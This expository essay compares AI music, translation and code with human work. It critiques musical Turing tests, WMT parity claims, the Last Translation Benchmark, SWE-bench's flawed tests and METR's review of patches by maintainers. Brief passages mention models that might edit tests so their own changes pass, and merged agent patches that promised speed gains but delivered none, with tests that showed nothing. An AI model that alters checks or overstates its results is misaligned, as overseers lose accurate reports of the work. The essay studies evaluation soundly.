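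The AI's contribution to these successes is hard to separate from the work of the people behind them, who may write lyrics, choose among many outputs and run the promotion. Xania Monet, another AI singer with chart entries, is the project of a poet who says the lyrics draw on her own life. Sienna Rose also had many more chances of a hit than most human singers do, because the act released 45 tracks in about ten weeks.

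Deezer's figures for its whole service suggest that such hits are rare. The April numbers come from VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions*.

| | November 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of daily uploads | 34% | 44% |
| AI share of all streams | About 0.5% | 1% to 3% |
| Share of those AI streams that were fraudulent | Up to 70% | 85% |

Excluding fraudulent streams, which mostly come from bots that play tracks to collect royalties, AI music accounted for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams in April. This small share doesn't show that people dislike AI music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, and that it had excluded more than 42 million by October 2026. New uploads also have to compete with decades of music that people already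 know.

The 2016 task list set a market standard, a pop song "good enough to reach the US Top 40". Reaching number one on a single-genre digital chart doesn't meet it, because topping a narrow chart takes far fewer buyers than doing well on a general one. Even a Top 40 place could owe a lot to curiosity about AI. A chart might also ban AI songs, however popular they were, and 60% of people in Deezer's second survey wanted major charts to exclude fully AI-generated tracks. Releasing AI songs and professional writers' songs under invented names, with equal promotion, would measure their appeal more directly.

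### Ariza's criticism of musical Turing tests

People were running blind tests of computer music long before Suno. In 1992, about 2,000 visitors to an AI conference took a test comparing Mozart with imitations by EMI, a program by the composer David Cope. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Cope claimed "absolutely no scientific value" for the test and argued only that machine-composed music had some stylistic validity. Others have since cited his music as an example of a machine winning a musical Turing test.

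Christopher Ariza, a composer and researcher, criticised such comparisons in a 2009 article, *The Interrogator as Critic*. Unlike Turing's interrogator, a listener hears only finished pieces and can't ask the composer why the second verse changes key. Ariza argued that the result is just a survey of listeners, and that calling it a Turing test wrongly suggests that it measures machine thought. According to the MIT notes, organisers also often compare a program's output with the same music that went into making it, and the machine may not be responsible for what the audience hears.

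Ariza is right that these tests don't measure thought, but a survey of listeners is the right evidence for the narrower claim that software can produce songs people take for human work. The worries about copying and responsibility are more serious. A program that stitches together passages of Mozart may sound like Mozart without being able to compose. Kader and Karmaker describe software that searches the output for passages resembling the training data. People can then listen to the passages it flags, but outsiders can use the software only if they have access to that data. Organisers can reduce the human contribution by picking outputs at random, as Stammer and colleagues did with Suno.

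Another objection is that these tests reward imitation. Loughran and O'Neill (2016), in *Generative Music Evaluation*, ask why we should limit machines to a human level of creativity. A program that invented a wonderful new kind of music might fail because no human writes like that, while one that recycled clichés could pass. Lerch and colleagues also discuss whether reproducing a style, such as that of Bach's chorales, is creative at all.

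The best defence of a test that can favour clichéd music over inventive music is that much of the demand for music is for familiar styles. A couple who want a wedding song in the style of their favourite band, for example, aren't asking for a new genre. Organisers who care about originality can choose human songs that critics praised for it, and can have the judges hear twenty songs from each source so that they notice if a system keeps reusing a few ideas. These steps would expose a system that relies on clichés, but the judges would still identify an inventive system as AI. To assess that system fairly, organisers would have to ask whether the music is new and good instead of who made it.

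### A new song by a particular artist

The 2016 list includes a song that could pass as a new one by Taylor Swift, which is a stricter standard than passing as human because most human songs could not pass as hers. A fan might reject a song because of the voice, the rhymes, or a subject Swift would never write about. The AI song and the real Swift song it is compared with would also be close in style, which may make small flaws easier to hear.

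Such a test would be hard to organise. The panel must not have heard the real songs, so either Swift would have to lend unreleased recordings or organisers would have to run the test within hours of a release. Artists also change their style, and fans might call a real song fake because it sounds unlike the last album, so organisers would need to report how often listeners accept the real songs as well as how often they accept the AI's.

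The closest existing tests involve imitations of Johann Sebastian Bach. Scientific American recounts that in 1997 an audience heard a pianist play one piece by Bach and one by Cope's software, and mistook the software's piece for Bach's. Stammer and colleagues also mention DeepBach, a 2017 program whose chorales were hard to distinguish from the originals. Bach's chorales follow strict rules, and neither program had to reproduce a famous singing voice. The 1997 audience also heard only one piece by the software, which may not have been typical of its work.

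A 2016 competition at Dartmouth College set a lower standard than the Swift condition. Its organisers wanted machine-made dance music that people couldn't tell from human work, "though perhaps not yet so advanced" as Daft Punk's, they wrote in The Conversation's *Looking for art in artificial intelligence*. Nobody appears to have published a blind test comparing AI songs with unreleased songs by a living pop star, so we don't yet know whether AI can meet the Swift condition.

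## Translation: claims of human parity and how they were tested

A translation, unlike a song, has to be faithful to a source text. If a German contract gives a tenant 30 days to pay and the English version gives 13, anyone who reads both languages can show that the translation is wrong. But most sentences have many acceptable translations, and choosing between two accurate ones takes judgment.

Translation panels usually rate quality rather than guess whether a human or a machine did the work. Someone who needs a contract in English cares whether the translation is accurate and readable, and a judge could identify the human translator by a typo that affects neither. The usual claim is therefore that machine translation has reached parity with human translation in quality, not that judges can't tell them apart.

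In 2020, Popel and colleagues tested a system called CUBBITT on English news translated into Czech. Most participants struggled to tell its translations from human ones, yet judges rated CUBBITT better at preserving the meaning and the human translators more fluent.

### How raters score a translation

In *direct assessment*, a rater marks a translation from 0 to 100, usually for how well it conveys the meaning of the source. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers often subtract the average of a rater's marks from each mark and divide the result by their standard deviation. A 70 from someone who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20 then counts the same as a 90 from someone who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10. The method is quick, but a mark doesn't show what the rater disliked.

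In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), professional translators instead mark each error in the text, give it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rate it minor or major. A formula then converts these marks into a score. In a widely used 2021 version by Freitag and colleagues, the penalty is 1 point for most minor errors and 5 for most major ones.

*Error Span Annotation* (ESA) combines the two methods. Raters highlight errors as minor or major without assigning categories, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect this to be more robust than direct assessment because raters choose the score just after highlighting the errors.

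For example, the German sentence "Der letzte Zug fährt um halb acht ab" means that the last train leaves at half past seven, although "halb acht" looks like "half eight". The marks for direct assessment and ESA below are invented, on the assumption that raters read quickly when they aren't asked to list errors.

| Method | "The last train leaves at half past eight." | "The last train drives off at half past seven." |
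|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | 85 | 70 |
| MQM | One major mistranslation: −5 | One minor problem of style: −1 |
| ESA | One major error, then a mark of 25 | One minor error, then a mark of 85 |

The version with the wrong time reads better, so a hurried rater may prefer it. A rater who searches for errors is more likely to notice the wrong time. But under MQM's formula, five awkward phrases lower the score as much as one major error, even if that error makes someone miss the last train.

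### Microsoft's claim and the re-tests of 2018

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced human parity for news translated from Chinese into English, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They used a test set from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated how accurately each translation conveyed the source, a method called direct assessment. Microsoft's best systems scored about as well as a new professional translation, and significantly better than translations by non-professionals recruited online.

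The 2016 task list also compared AI with similarly unskilled human translators, but it required parity for most types of text and most popular languages, while Microsoft had tested one type of text in one translation direction.

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the human and machine scores, a weaker standard than an equivalence test. The critics who re-tested the claim that year focused instead on who the raters were and what they were shown.

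For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and the professional translation, sometimes comparing single sentences and sometimes whole documents. The raters judged adequacy, or faithfulness to the meaning, separately from fluency.

| | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
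| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged the adequacy of single sentences, they preferred the machine translation, but not by a statistically significant margin. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the human translation, and the margin was significant. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. For example, if a system translates a company's name in two different ways, each sentence can look fine, but a reader of the whole article will think there are two companies.

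The professionals preferred the human translations for fluency even when judging single sentences, so context can't explain the whole difference from Microsoft's result. Microsoft had asked its raters only about meaning, and it had used crowd workers who scored each translation separately instead of professionals who compared translations directly. The fluency result doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

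In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way examined the source texts and the raters. About half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were originally in English. A human had translated them into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was in effect translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the first language, which makes it easier to translate back. Raters ranked the human translation above Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on those that came from English.

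Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and distinguished more clearly between the human and machine translations. The raters could also see neighbouring sentences, but the comparison by Läubli and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of context because it varied the context directly.

The two groups combined their work in a 2020 article, which reported that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than Microsoft's. They concluded that weaknesses in the evaluation had led to the finding of parity. Microsoft had followed what was then considered best practice, so the criticism applied to much of the field. A later system might still pass a better test.

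### Large language models at WMT24 and WMT25

WMT's organisers release texts that the systems haven't seen, collect translations from research teams and commercial services, and have people rate a selection. In 2024 they used ESA and added eight large language models to the competition. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 language pairs and is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The speech texts received the lowest scores in both 2024 and 2025.

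The 2025 evaluation followed much of the advice from the parity dispute. Every source text was originally written in the source language, and raters saw segments of about 100 words within whole documents. The organisers used software to choose difficult news, speech and social media texts. Raters used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two. In 15 of the 16 pairs, they scored a human translation, called the reference, alongside the systems' translations.

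The organisers group entries into clusters so that every entry in a higher cluster scored significantly better than every entry in a lower one. The human reference reached the top cluster in six of the 15 language pairs. It was alone there in five of them and shared the cluster with two systems in the sixth, English to Korean. In the other nine pairs, at least one system scored significantly higher than the human reference, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in eight of them.

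| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Human's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3–4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9–12 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9–11 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 11–13 |
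| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 |

This is good evidence that for several major language pairs, raters now prefer the best systems' output to a translation a client might buy from an agency. With about 18 systems in each pair, one might beat the human translation by luck, but the same system would not come out ahead in eight pairs by luck.

The systems were compared with the translations the organisers received, not with the best work humans can do. Different sponsors paid for different languages, so several agencies were involved and quality may have varied. Kocmi and colleagues point out that professionals prepared the references, but that these don't necessarily get the editing that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. The Russian reference may have been weak. When the organisers had two AI models check the references, it got the lowest average, which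 agrees with its poor result from human raters. But the AI models also gave the Icelandic reference a low average, and human raters put it about ten points ahead of the best system.

Raters also have their own tastes, and may mark an unusual but correct phrase as an error. On texts rated by everyone assigned to a language pair, the average correlation between two raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese. Random disagreement mostly makes it harder to tell the entries apart. A shared preference for one style is worse, because it can move the human translation up or down the ranking, and more ratings from the same kind of people won't correct it. For English to Czech and for Czech to German, the organisers list a single annotator, so one person's taste could have affected every score.

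The two English-to-Ukrainian annotators took an average of 23 seconds per segment, roughly the time an adult needs to read the source alone, so they may have skimmed. They still agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, and across all the languages speed did not predict agreement, but two people who skim may overlook the same errors.

The Maasai result is almost no evidence about parity, although Maasai is one of the nine pairs in which a system outscored the human reference. The reference scored 9.6 out of 100, Gemini led it by 0.2 points, and the correlation between raters was 0.17. Something had gone badly wrong with the references, the ratings or both.

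A researcher with experience of human translation checked the Serbian results more closely. The original raters had missed some non-existent words, marked some correct passages as errors, and heavily penalised some systems for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The researcher re-rated nine translations of 40 documents and found that the official results had probably underrated the human. In the new ratings, the human was about level with GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system based on a Tencent model, but Gemini still had fewer errors and a higher overall score. This is only one person's assessment.

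The researcher also marked "rewards", passages that departed from the wording of the source but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. They made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a middle-ranked system that made many grammatical errors, had the highest share, at 5.7%. A method that only subtracts points for errors gives no credit for such passages. This may partly explain why literary texts got the highest scores in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a translation can be free of errors without capturing the author's voice. The English literary text was also a single amateur story that the organisers had not selected for difficulty.

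### WMT26 and the changing human reference

WMT (2026) has scheduled this year's conference for 28 and 29 October in Budapest. The findings paper has not yet appeared, but the ratings are already out. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the release contains 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors for 48 systems. Raters classed 49% of the errors as major. They used a new version of ESA, described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which shows several translations of the same source together. If two versions give different departure times, the rater has an obvious reason to check the original.

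Comparisons with humans will be harder to interpret this year. WMT planned to have no human reference for many language pairs and encouraged translators to edit machine output for the rest. According to its page on automatic evaluation, some references would be "pseudo-references", which software selects and reviews. Professionals normally edit machine output as part of their work, so edited translations may be a realistic point of comparison. But a system that matches an edited machine translation has matched a human and a machine working together, which doesn't show how it compares with a human working alone.

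An early automatic ranking suggests that the difference could be large. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI evaluator to rank the entries in each of 21 language pairs. The edited human entry averaged a rank of 1.3, and the entry that humans wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Editing may have produced better translations, or the evaluator may give better ranks to text that resembles machine output. The paper leaves the question to the official human ratings.

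### The Last Translation Benchmark

A high average score can hide a few disastrous errors. Suppose a system's translations score 92 on 98 out of 100 sentences and 0 on the other two, while a human's score 88 on every sentence. The system has the higher average, about 90, but a company translating safety notices might prefer the human.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark to find such failures. It replaces the overall mark with *verification rules*, written conditions that a translation of one item must meet. For the German train sentence, a rule might require the departure time to be 7:30. A translation that says "half past eight" would fail, while one that says "drives off at half past seven" would pass despite its awkward style.

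One of the benchmark's items is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to be translated into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, but these nurses must be men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestra*. The rule forbids that word and similar ones. The human translator used a masculine word for a health worker instead.

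Contributors create an item in five steps:

1. Choose a source and target language and enter a text, image, recording or video.
2. Write a correct translation.
3. Look at translations by up to ten AI systems and find out what they got wrong.
4. Write rules that a correct translation would pass. There are 1.8 per item on average.
5. Have an AI model check every translation against every rule. The human translation must pass, and no more than two of the automatic ones may.

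Another contributor who knows both languages then reviews the item and checks that an expert translator could pass it. By 1 September, the benchmark had 3,456 accepted items in 109 languages. A system's score is the percentage of items on which its translation passes every rule. Zouhar and colleagues evaluated 29 systems on 911 text items chosen partly for difficulty.

An AI model, called the verifier, also does the official checking. A model that misses the clue about the nurses when translating the sentence might miss it again when grading somebody else's translation. The rule tells the verifier what to look for, which creates the asymmetry Wei described between doing a task and checking it.

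The table compares the human translations with those of the two best systems. The ranges cover six AI models. Each model served both as a verifier, which was given the rules, and as a generic judge, which gave an overall mark without them.

| | Human | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every rule | 90.0–99.9% | 37.4–43.8% | 28.1–36.1% |
| Mark from generic AI judges | 61.9–90.8 | 72.1–95.4 | 76.4–89.7 |
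| Mark from human annotators without the rules | 81.4 | 77.0 | Not rated |
| Mark from human annotators with the rules | 90.8 | 68.1 | Not rated |

Four of the six verifiers passed at least 99% of the human translations, and the other two passed 90% and 91%. All six generic judges gave Gemini a higher average mark than the human, and five did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same models can therefore give opposite results for the same translations, depending on whether someone tells them what to check.

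The human marks come from 22 annotators, who rated a sample of 317 items with contrastive ESA, first without the rules and then with them. They preferred the human translations both times, but the gap grew from 4.4 points to 22.7. The annotators may have overlooked the errors until they read the rules. Reading the rules may also have led them to give one detail more weight than they otherwise would have. We can't separate these explanations, because the annotators always saw the rules second and the rules came from the person who had written the human translation. The seven entries ranked in the same order both times, which suggests that the rules mainly changed how far apart the entries seemed.

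The systems mostly failed to detect the difficulty, but could usually handle it when the request described it. When the researchers included the rules in the translation request, the average pass rate across the language models they tested rose from 7% to 90%. Rules that the models wrote themselves raised it only to 13%. Some of the human-written rules nearly give away the answer, for example by stating which meaning of a word is correct. Even so, a customer who knows what might go wrong could get a much better translation by mentioning it.

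The items were selected to be difficult, so a pass rate of about 40% doesn't mean that the best system mistranslates most ordinary text. Contributors kept an item only if most of the systems on the platform failed it, and they made ten attempts on average before submitting one. Zouhar and colleagues call the result a stress test and say that it doesn't estimate typical quality. Gemini can therefore outscore agency translators on whole documents and still fail most of these items. Selection doesn't explain all of the failures, because 19 of the 29 systems never appeared on the platform and also scored poorly. The best of those 19, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed between 15% and 23%. However, they may share weaknesses with the systems that contributors used to choose the items.

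The human pass rate of about 99% is even harder to interpret. The same person wrote the translation and the rules, knew what the trap was, and could submit the item only if the translation passed. A translator who saw only the source might also miss that the nurses were men, or not know the slang in another item. The reviewers thought an expert could pass, but nobody measured how often experts do. The benchmark therefore shows that good translations of these items exist and that the systems usually don't produce them unaided, but it doesn't measure the gap between the systems and a working translator.

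The rules also require some judgment. A rule about a departure time is about as objective as an answer key, but when a rule asks for wordplay on the sound of a word, somebody has to decide whether the joke still works. One rule, for a Japanese complaint about spam accounts, rejects the literal Spanish *zombis de impresiones* because it doesn't explain the slang. Another translator might have kept the phrase because it was vivid and trusted readers to work out what it meant. Because each rule covers one difficulty, a translation can pass all of them and still contain an error that the contributor never thought of.

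To make the missing comparison with people, the organisers could give independent professional translators the 911 source texts without the rules, under the same conditions as the AI systems, and check their translations with the same verifiers. The organisers could also write rules for a random sample of ordinary documents before any system had translated them. Pass rates on that sample would show how often people and machines make serious errors in everyday work, which WMT's average marks and a collection of known failures do not measure.

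## Code: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

Programmers have long used conditions much like the Last Translation Benchmark's verification rules. A *unit test* is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. It might give a sorting function the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3.

As in the quicksort task, such tests can establish how code behaves, but people still have to judge how readable it is. They also judge whether it fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change years later. In an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, the *maintainers* make these judgments. A contributor submits a *patch*, or set of edits, in a *pull request*. A maintainer then *merges* it into the project, asks for changes or turns it down. Merging clearly counts as acceptance, because the maintainer has to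 maintain the code afterwards.

### How SWE-bench scores a repair

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, grades repairs to real software by tests alone. Its items come from 12 open-source projects in the Python programming language. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a problem in one of these projects becomes a scored item. In outline, the steps are:

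1. Choose an *issue*, a written report of a bug or a missing feature, that the project has already resolved.
2. Find the pull request that resolved it, and separate the human's repair, called the *gold patch*, from the tests.
3. Restore the project's code to its state before the repair.
4. Identify the tests that fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place, and the tests that pass both times.
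5. Give the model the issue and the old code, but not the tests.
6. Apply the model's patch and run both sets of tests. The model solves the item only if every test passes.

Suppose the issue is that a sorting function crashes on an empty list. A test in the first set gives the function an empty list and checks that it returns an empty list. A test in the second set checks that it still sorts 3, 1, 2. A patch that always returned an empty list would pass the first test and fail the second.

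Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, so the tests may reject a different repair that works just as well. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove items with this problem. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 items, and OpenAI kept 500 as *SWE-bench Verified*.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch blocks internet access when it runs the benchmark and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human solution. It also tells the model not to change the tests. Otherwise, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match, and a correct fix would then fail the original tests.

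### Faults in the tests

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In February 2026, it reported that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests or descriptions. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tests that reject correct work cause failures and so are bound to be unusually common among problems that a good model often fails.

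About 36% of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow because they required details the description didn't specify. In a problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what its code does.

Another 19% had tests that covered work the description didn't request. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues, but the benchmark item describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

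The audit also found signs that models had seen some problems or their solutions in training, which raises scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce human-written fixes or the wording of problems. This knowledge helps most when a test is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Because narrow tests lower a score and memorised solutions raise it, the score alone doesn't show how large either effect is.

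OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts write a list of requirements for each task so that a model has enough information without being told how to write the code. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately.

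| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Problems found faulty | About 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of those reviewed | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27% or 34% |

The bottom row includes only the faults that reviewers found, so either set may contain more. Even so, the 16% for SWE-bench Verified is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

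Models can pass some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but the best had already reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. On other broken tasks, a model may guess or remember the detail that the tests require. We therefore can't correct a score just by subtracting the broken tasks, which was also true of FrontierMath's faulty answer key. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

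### Asking the maintainers

Even perfect tests would not measure whether anyone wants the code. Researchers judged AI repairs by whether they were accepted well before language models could write them. The program Repairnator watched open-source projects for failures and proposed patches. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (2019) sets two conditions for a "human-competitive" patch: the program has to produce it before a human does, and a human developer has to judge it good enough to merge. A correct patch might fail the second condition because it ignores the project's style.

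The researchers gave Repairnator, an automatic program repair tool, a fake human identity so that developers wouldn't reject its patches for coming from a machine. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018) reports that developers had merged five of its patches. This shows that Repairnator could sometimes write patches developers would accept, but not how often.

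In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison between automatic grading and maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged.

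The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where such reviews usually happen, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They also estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge.

METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. It sorted the reasons for rejection into three main groups:

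- The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or contains bugs.
- The patch breaks other code in the project.
- The code is of poor quality, for example because it is wordy or ignores the project's standards.

The first two reasons mostly concern matters of fact that the tests missed. Maintainers can usually demonstrate such faults, so their rejection of patches that pass the tests isn't only a matter of taste. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without resolving the issue. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

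### Adjusting for the human patches

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. All of the human patches pass the automatic tests, so the test scores need no adjustment. If the same model passes the tests on 75% of the issues, the gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate is 41 percentage points before the adjustment and 25 after.

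Across METR's five models, the average gap between the benchmark score and the merge rate was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The trade publication LeadDev gives the correct baseline but presents 24.2 points as the unadjusted gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* explains the adjustment, but its headline figure is easy to mistake for the share of patches the maintainers actually rejected. The maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI patches that had passed the tests, depending on the model, and about a third of the human ones.

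Dividing by the baseline assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the adjusted rate in the example would be (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or about 41%. The baseline also rests on 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate between 43% and 63%. METR's stated margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

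METR also used a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% ready. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the AI models still scored roughly half what they had scored on the tests. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on maintainers being strict about finishing details. The exact size of the gap is less certain. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so a strict individual could account for some of the difference.

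The analysis also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests may be more common than this result implies. If they are, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is somewhat smaller than METR's estimate.

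METR's most important caveat is that the AI models had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and the human patches in the study were the finished versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

The review also differed from normal practice. Maintainers couldn't run the tests or the usual style checks, and the issues were old. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches or guessed from the style which patches were AI-written. METR removed the AI models' leftover debugging files and told maintainers not to require tests with a patch, which favoured the models.

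### Results with newer models

The newest model in METR's study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The main evidence on later models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks for the benchmark and turned their idea of a mergeable patch into written criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are *blockers*, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, raise or lower the score of a patch that meets all the blockers.

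In one task, the model has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it wherever the program prints a warning. In a multi-line warning, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, so a test that checks the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer required consistent use of the function before accepting a patch, so this one failed.

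Software checks what can be tested automatically, including whether a model's own tests fail on the unrepaired code, as useful tests should. Another AI model grades qualities such as readability. Maintainers therefore influence the grades mainly through the criteria and don't review each patch themselves. This makes the grading easier to repeat, but a patch could meet every criterion and still have a fault that the maintainer would notice on reading it.

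Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds harder tasks and stricter criteria.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The merge rate these scores imply is at least as high as the score itself, because a patch that meets all the blockers can still lose points for style. So if every attempt counts equally, Opus 5.5 met all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The benchmark doesn't report how often human patches pass the same review, which was METR's most useful comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the models and how much to demanding criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates the previous version "Not enough info".

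Results are much better on a benchmark graded by tests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the data company's private code. Its best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. The tasks and the number of attempts differ from FrontierCode's, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the contrast fits METR's finding that passing tests is easier than getting code accepted by maintainers.

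A patch may be acceptable by itself and still make the next change harder. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, an opinion piece by the head of a software-testing company, describes an experiment called SlopCodeBench, in which AI agents had to keep extending their own code as the requirements changed. The code became wordier in about 90% of runs and was 2.2 times as wordy as the code in 48 human-maintained projects. A test suite or a single merge decision would not reveal this decline.

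### Merges in everyday work

The share of AI pull requests that people merge in real projects is an imperfect measure of what the AI can do alone, because the person who decides has often helped to produce the work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 pull requests by AI agents. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any corrections and handled the merge. A merge in these cases shows that someone found the work useful, but the developer may have supplied part of it.

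*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 717 pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. Some merged work depended on feedback or edits from reviewers, and some rejections had more to do with how the project was run than with the agent's code. For example, a maintainer may close a good patch because someone else has already fixed the bug.

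Comparisons with human contributors have the same problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at patches meant to make programs faster and found that projects merged 41% of the agents' patches and 80% of the humans'. But humans often merge their own patches. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' patches and 35% of the humans', a small difference.

Maintainers can also accept work that doesn't do what it promises. The same researchers measured 30 merged patches that agents had written to make programs faster, and nine gave no significant gain in speed or made the program slower. An objective speed test would have caught these failures. Most of the 30 patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave no evidence of an improvement.

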